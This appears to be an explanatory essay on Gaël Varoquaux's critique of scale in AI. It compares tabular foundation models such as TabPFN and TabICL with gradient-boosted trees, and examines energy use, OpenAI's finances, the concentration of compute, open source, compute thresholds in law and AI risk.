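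This is good evidence that how well a method suits the data can matter more than size. The rules for choosing datasets also remove much of the worry about hand-picked examples. But one rule excluded any table on which a simple linear model came close to the more complex ones, so the study cannot show how often the simplest methods are enough. The study also trained every network from scratch on each table, so none had learned from other tables.

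### How a table foundation model predicts

TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, removed that last handicap. It is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, but its developers trained it on artificial tables. It works in three steps:

1. The developers generate millions of tables. For each one, a program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, assigns a random formula to each link and passes random numbers through it. Some of the resulting quantities become columns, and one becomes the answer to predict.
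2. They hide some of the answers in each table and train the network to predict them from the remaining rows. The loss is −log q, where q is the network's probability for the true answer. Over many tables, the network learns a general procedure for getting from examples to predictions.
3. A user supplies a new table, for example 1,000 past patients with known outcomes and 50 new ones without. The network processes all the rows together and outputs a probability for each new patient. Its parameters do not change, so the user has no training to do.

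The third step is called in-context learning because the network learns the task from the examples in its input. A chatbot does something similar when a user shows it a few worked answers before asking a question.

The drawback is the amount of computation required. A transformer uses an operation called attention, which compares each item in the input with every other. It makes about a million comparisons for 1,000 rows and a hundred million for 10,000. The second version, TabPFNv2, treats every cell as a separate item and repeats the comparison of rows for each column. For n rows and m columns, its computation grows as n²m + nm².

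*TabICL* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), from Varoquaux's team, reduces this computation by splitting it into stages. The network first compares the cells in each column with 128 summary vectors instead of with one another, so the work in this stage grows only in proportion to the number of rows. It then relates the columns within each row and compresses the row into a single list of 512 numbers. Finally, it compares the rows once for the whole table. The total computation is n² + nm² for n rows and m columns. For 10,000 rows and 100 columns, the formulas give about 10 billion units of work for TabPFNv2 and 200 million for TabICL. The measured difference was smaller, with TabPFNv2 taking 100 seconds and TabICL 20, because the formulas leave out how long each unit takes. TabICL makes larger tables practical, but doubling the rows still quadruples the n² term.

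The 2022 study also influenced TabICL's design. Trees had done well because they suit tables, so the team generated 30% of the artificial data with XGBoost to let the network learn from tree-like patterns. On 200 datasets, TabICL was about as accurate as TabPFNv2 and beat all the other methods. On tables with more than 10,000 rows, it also beat CatBoost.

### Trees and networks in 2026

In February 2026 the same team wrote that table foundation models had "dethroned" gradient boosting at the top of the benchmarks. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested a new version of the team's model on two collections, of 51 and 300 datasets. Without tuning, it beat heavily tuned versions of XGBoost and CatBoost, as well as the best previous foundation model. The team was evaluating its own model, but others have reached similar conclusions about table foundation models in general. *Distributional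 Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that they now frequently beat boosted trees on small and medium tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026), by TabPFN's developers, states that they have displaced trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks with tables of that size.

Results on hospital data are more mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) gives scores for XGBoost and TabPFN-3 on eight health datasets, including these four (higher is better):

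| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 ± 0.022 | 0.842 ± 0.028 |
| Heart | 0.885 ± 0.041 | 0.901 ± 0.029 |
| MIMIC | 0.819 ± 0.005 | 0.792 ± 0.010 |
| eICU | 0.792 ± 0.002 | 0.759 ± 0.005 |

TabPFN-3 leads on the first two, but by less than the uncertainty in the scores. XGBoost leads on MIMIC and eICU, two databases of intensive-care records, by much more than the uncertainty. Two datasets are too few to establish a rule, but a hospital would have good reason to try both methods on its own data.

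In the 2024 paper, Varoquaux and colleagues wrote that on tables, tree-based models "produce better predictions, and are much faster" than neural networks. The claim about better predictions is now out of date for small and medium tables. It was already doubtful when the authors revised the paper in March 2025 and kept the sentence, because Varoquaux's team had published TabICL a month earlier.

The second half depends on whether one counts the time spent on tuning and training or only the work of making predictions. Tuning CatBoost took about three minutes per 1,000 rows on an ordinary processor, while TabICL took 1.1 seconds for the whole job on an expensive GPU. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) also reports that TabPFN made its predictions in a fraction of the time needed to tune and train XGBoost. But once a tree-based model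 is ready, each prediction takes only a few simple comparisons. A foundation model must use the training table again for every batch of new rows, although storing intermediate results helps. For a bank that checks millions of payments a day, trees may still be much cheaper.

This history partly supports Sutton's view that specialised methods win only at first, since the trees' lead on small and medium tables lasted only a few years after the 2022 study. But the networks that overtook them are not large. TabICLv2 has about 28 million parameters, less than half as many as AlexNet had in 2012. In a test with 16 labelled rows per table, it also beat Claude Opus 4.6, a leading language model of early 2026. So the premise that many useful problems do not need large models still holds for tables, even though trees, the critique's favourite example of small models, have lost their lead.

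### A new race for scale

Varoquaux is not sure that table models will stay small. In January 2026, he wrote that he feared the field was heading "into a race for scale again", and he presented TabICL as an attempt to bring the cost down.

There are some signs of such a race. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the number of rows that TabPFN can handle rose from 1,000 in the first version to 1,000,000 in the third, which also compresses rows before comparing them. Large companies have also joined in. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Google trained its TabFM model on hundreds of millions of artificial tables, compared with about 35 million for TabICLv2. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on a model from Neuralk-AI, cites a competitor from NVIDIA.

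For now, a university team can still compete. Training one TabICLv2 model took 24.5 days on a single high-end GPU, a tiny fraction of the computation a leading language model needs, and the team did part of the work on French public supercomputers. Their tests showed that the largest gain came from a more varied generator of artificial tables, which takes ingenuity more than hardware.

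## Energy, concentrated power and the risks of AI

Small models can match or beat large ones on tabular data, but companies are still racing to build large ones, and other people bear part of the cost. The critique's third premise is that the costs of scale grow faster than its benefits, and its fourth is that scale concentrates power in a few companies. Most of the evidence that Varoquaux and his co-authors gave for these two premises dates from 2024 or earlier, so it can be checked against later figures.

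### The rebound effect

Varoquaux and colleagues acknowledge that engineers keep reducing the energy use and cost of each query to a model of a given size. They doubt that this will reduce total energy use and spending, because of the rebound effect, in which people use a technology more as it becomes cheaper to use, and total consumption can rise. Economists also call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it in an 1865 book about coal.

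Efficiency gains raise total energy use only when the number of queries grows by a larger factor than efficiency does. If each query used a tenth of the energy and people made thirty times as many, total use would triple. If they made only five times as many, it would fall by half. How much the number of queries grows varies between applications. A hospital does not get ten times as many patients because each diagnosis costs less, but a manufacturer may well put a cheap chatbot into every television and refrigerator.

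The paper's main example from AI is AlexNet, whose developers showed that a few graphics processors could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Researchers went on to use many more graphics processors rather than keep training small, and training a recent language model takes millions of processor-hours. The example shows that total computing use rose after a gain in efficiency, but not how much of the rise the gain caused. Newer models also attracted users and investors because they could do things that older ones could not.

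Because of the rebound effect, the efficient research that the authors want to reward could raise total energy use if cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, draw on the scale critique and propose a cap on total resource consumption to prevent this. Conference reviewers cannot impose such a cap, so a government or the operator of a large service would have to do it.

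### Electricity

Varoquaux and colleagues report that training a large language model can emit up to 550 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but they worry more about inference. Google attributed 60% of its AI energy use to inference, and Meta about a third of its AI carbon footprint. Assuming 10 million ChatGPT users a day, the researchers estimated that answering queries would use more energy than training within a few weeks. Later growth in use supports their concern. OpenAI announced in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and smaller training runs do not reduce the energy that a popular model uses afterwards.

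Their forecast for data centres now looks less accurate. They wrote that electricity use by data centres and AI would double in two years and pass Japan's total, about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh), in 2026. They cited the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2024*, but the agency's central estimate for 2026 was just over 800 TWh, up from 460 in 2022, within a range of 620 to 1,050. Its figures also included cryptocurrencies. In *Energy and AI* (April 2025), the agency estimated that data centres had used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that this would more than double in six years, to about 945 TWh in 2030.

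Global shares also hide local effects, because a data centre draws its power from one regional grid. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Running at that level all year would use about 8.3 TWh, or 2% of what all the world's data centres used in 2024. The paper's claim that data centres put noticeable pressure on national grids is therefore better supported than its global forecast.

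### OpenAI's revenue and losses

The authors argued that the cost of running large models threatened the business model of AI. They cited reports that running ChatGPT cost OpenAI $700,000 a day in 2023 and that the company would lose about $5 billion in 2024. The New York Times article they cited for the loss, by Mike Isaac and Erin Griffith, also gave expected revenue of about $3.7 billion. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026).

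| | 2024 (full year) | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Loss | $5 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Implied costs | $8.7 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Costs per dollar of revenue | $2.35 | $2.09 |

OpenAI lost more than twice as much in three months as it had expected to lose in the whole of 2024, so the authors were right that growth alone would not soon make it profitable. But its annualised revenue grew about 10.8-fold and its annualised costs about 9.6-fold, so by this measure costs did not grow faster than benefits. The comparison is rough, because an adjusted loss leaves out some expenses, and the trend may not last. In December 2026, Fortune reported that annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, although OpenAI described itself as "rapidly growing".

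The losses also include spending on research and on training future models, so they do not show that OpenAI loses money on each answer. Revenue is a poor measure of benefit, since it leaves out what free users gain and what other people lose through pollution or higher electricity prices. Supporting the third premise requires costs and benefits in comparable units, but the authors mostly compare compute with benchmark scores. Their most relevant evidence is a 2019 study from Booking.com, which found that beyond a certain point better model performance no longer brought the company more value. The study covers a single company and predates today's language models.

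### From chips to influence

Varoquaux and colleagues trace the concentration of power to hardware. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip when they wrote, cost up to $40,000, and large cloud companies got privileged access during a shortage. Most other developers have to rent computing power from those companies, and training one large model can cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. In January 2025, Varoquaux wrote that only one company made the chips everyone needed and that most of the world rented from "big landlords". This is slightly overstated, because Google trains its models on chips it designed itself, but few organisations could do the same.

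The cloud companies also invest in the developers who rent from them. Three of them provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and one investment firm estimated that start-ups pay up to 80–90% of their early funding to cloud providers. If a cloud company invests $1 billion in a start-up that spends $800 million of it on the investor's servers, the investor gets most of its own money back as revenue and keeps its shares. In January 2026, Varoquaux warned that such circular investments could feed a bubble.

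Owners of computing power can also influence what others do with it. OpenAI got access to Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft got an exclusive licence to build OpenAI's GPT models into its products. Jasper, a start-up that sold writing help based on GPT, then had to compete with ChatGPT, a similar service from its own supplier. University teams without an industrial partner have become rarer in research that needs a lot of compute. Varoquaux and his co-authors argue that such dependence discourages work that might challenge the companies' approach. This is plausible, but they do not measure how often it happens.

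Control of the models themselves is less concentrated. In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A company can therefore avoid depending on one supplier's model by running an open-weight one, although it still has to buy or rent the hardware.

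### Why compute would confer power

The fourth premise seems to conflict with the first. If scale does not drive performance, owning a lot of hardware should bring little advantage, and a clever laboratory with a few processors should be able to compete. On the strong reading of the critique, the only answer is that power comes from a mistaken belief that larger models are better, which leads investors, customers and reviewers to give money and attention to whoever can build them. But competitors can profit from this mistake by offering the same quality for less money. Varoquaux noted that DeepSeek R1 shook the financial markets because it showed how much cheaper reasoning models could be.

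A better reply, on the moderate reading, is that compute can be necessary without being enough. Even with an efficient model, a company needs a great deal of compute to answer a billion people's queries, and researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Many small models also depend on large ones for their training data. Ravindran and colleagues, who favour small models, accept that this leaves the expensive work concentrated in "a few large teacher models".

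This reply resolves the conflict but weakens the proposed solution. If the companies' power came from a belief about scale, researchers could reduce it by changing what they reward. But to the extent that their power comes from the real usefulness of compute, new norms for judging papers will do little, and competition law, public computing centres or methods that need less hardware are more likely remedies.

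### Open source and frugal AI

Varoquaux has spent much of his career on one such remedy, open-source software, which anyone can inspect, run and change. In his speech on receiving France's National Order of Merit in October 2025, he described two "battles", one for science and one for making its tools available to everyone. He thought both had been won, since open source was everywhere and algorithms were attracting billions of dollars, but he called the victory "bitter". He asked what good the software had done if Elon Musk could buy Twitter and turn it into a "fascist machine".

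Varoquaux concluded that code and equations would not be enough to make a better world. "Money is power," he said, and open source needed economic ambitions of its own, which is also his argument for Probabl. He does not claim that openness alone will disperse power. One reason is that free software also lowers costs for the largest companies. In a June 2024 post, he complained that commercial products such as Amazon's SageMaker profit from libraries like scikit-learn without contributing to them.

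The other part of the remedy is frugal AI, which does a task with little computation, energy and data, as TabICL does for tables. In Ravindran and colleagues' procedure for frugal AI, a developer first decides exactly what the task requires, then asks whether it needs AI at all, and then chooses the smallest model that meets the requirement with a safety margin.

This suits a hospital or a tax office better than open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance how much computation will be enough. Ravindran and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. About 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity in 50 hours, using less than 1% as many agent-hours. Ravindran and colleagues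 conclude that breaking a problem into parts can beat brute force. But the small group solved a different problem, so this does not show that 100 agents could have produced the main proof.

Openness raises a safety objection that frugality does not. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it, correct it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also say that open models benefit research and transparency.

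The objection is weak against scikit-learn or a small table model, which would be of little use to most criminals. It is much stronger against a general-purpose model that can find security flaws in software. Varoquaux values open source for the independence it gives users, but with such a model there is a real trade-off, because a company that cannot cut users off also cannot stop them from doing harm.

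### Present and speculative risks

In the 2024 paper, Varoquaux and colleagues distinguish between risks that are already visible and those that are "more speculative given today's systems". Their example of a visible risk is a medical system that misses disease more often in groups that have historically had worse care. The speculative risks would come from AI systems far more powerful than those of the time.

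Varoquaux and his coauthors connect some of the visible harms of AI to scale. Developers have trained image generators on LAION, a family of datasets with up to billions of captioned pictures from the internet. Researchers found that the larger versions contained a larger share of objectionable content, and in 2023 a researcher reported finding child sexual abuse material in the datasets. Several sites took the datasets down, but developers had already trained dozens of models on them. Nobody can check billions of images by hand, so this is good evidence that collecting more data can make quality harder to control.

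In his own writing, Varoquaux has said much more about visible harms. He described a study he worked on that measured how well a language model's stated confidence matched its accuracy on famous people's birth dates. The match was reasonable for Americans, but the model was severely overconfident about people from South-East Asia. He also argues that no dataset is unbiased in an absolute sense, because bias is a gap between the data and a particular use. A model trained on past salaries will accurately reproduce the underpayment of women, which makes it useful for studying discrimination but harmful for setting pay.

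Varoquaux and his co-authors claim that concentrated power makes both kinds of risk worse by weakening checks and balances, but they give the point only one sentence. If every hospital bought its diagnostic software from one supplier, for example, a bias in it would affect patients everywhere, and the supplier would have less reason to let outsiders look for it. A very powerful system would give its few owners even more control. Concentration therefore increases the danger from the owners of AI, but it may reduce the danger from everyone else, since a government can inspect five companies more easily than five thousand, and a company can block a criminal from a model that it runs itself.

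Some of the risks have become less speculative since then. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out in testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Varoquaux has said little about catastrophic risk under his own name. In the posts on his website from June 2024 to January 2026, he does not discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control, and his remarks on related questions do not show what he thinks about this. He wrote in February 2025 that general superintelligence was still far off, but someone who holds that view could consider the eventual danger large or small. In a column on bias, he described alignment, the effort to make AI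 systems follow intended goals and values, mainly as a choice of whose values to build in. In January 2025 he called AI "neither good nor bad".

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Varoquaux and colleagues criticise such rules in passing, as examples of the assumption that larger models are more powerful and more dangerous.

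Later events support part of this criticism. The American threshold would not have covered the leading Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But lawmakers also considered signs of danger other than compute. Biden's order set a limit a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and under the AI Act the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Developers can estimate training compute before building a model, but they can test for dangerous abilities only afterwards. So compute is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are, and regulators will have to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve.

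### Advisory roles

Early in 2024 Varoquaux served on the French government's AI committee. The committee made 25 recommendations, including building up computing power in France and Europe. This would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers but fits less easily with a critique of scale. When Varoquaux later listed what had struck him personally, he wrote about the loss of privacy, the huge cost of AI and the concentration of power. He noted that Europe has tried to protect privacy through regulation, but that it is hard to regulate services that others control. He also thought that France and Europe had to produce their share of digital services, or their economic balance would suffer.

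He is also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Both the November 2025 update and the February 2026 edition list him. Senior advisers comment on a full draft, and the writers decide which comments to use. Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer or adviser.

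So readers cannot take the report's conclusions as Varoquaux's, and some of them fit poorly with his published work. The 2026 edition concludes that using more compute for initial training still improves models. To focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, it also leaves out bias, privacy and environmental damage, which the previous edition covered and he writes about most.

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, used the scale critique to argue against the first edition, published in January 2025. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) starts from system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that use the technology. A component's reliability therefore does not determine whether it is safe. An accurate face-recognition program is unsafe when a government uses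 it to persecute a minority. Pilots can safely use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because they get new measurements in flight and have trained for sudden changes.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction, since nobody can assess a model's safety without knowing where people will use it. He recommends simpler, more specialised models for safety-critical work. He cites Varoquaux and his co-authors on the mistake of equating size with quality, and adds that the rebound effect may cancel the environmental benefit of efficiency. His citation is not independent support for the critique, because he ran no tests and had written about AI and climate change with Varoquaux's co-author Whittaker in 2019.

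Dobbe argues that engineers can set clear limits for a system with one purpose and check that it stays within them. This supports frugal AI on safety grounds, which Varoquaux and his co-authors only touch on. But a small model can still be hard to understand. TabICL has a tiny fraction of the parameters of a leading language model, yet a doctor could not trace how it reached a prediction. A hospital would need to test TabICL on its own patients and decide who may overrule its predictions, as it would with a larger model.
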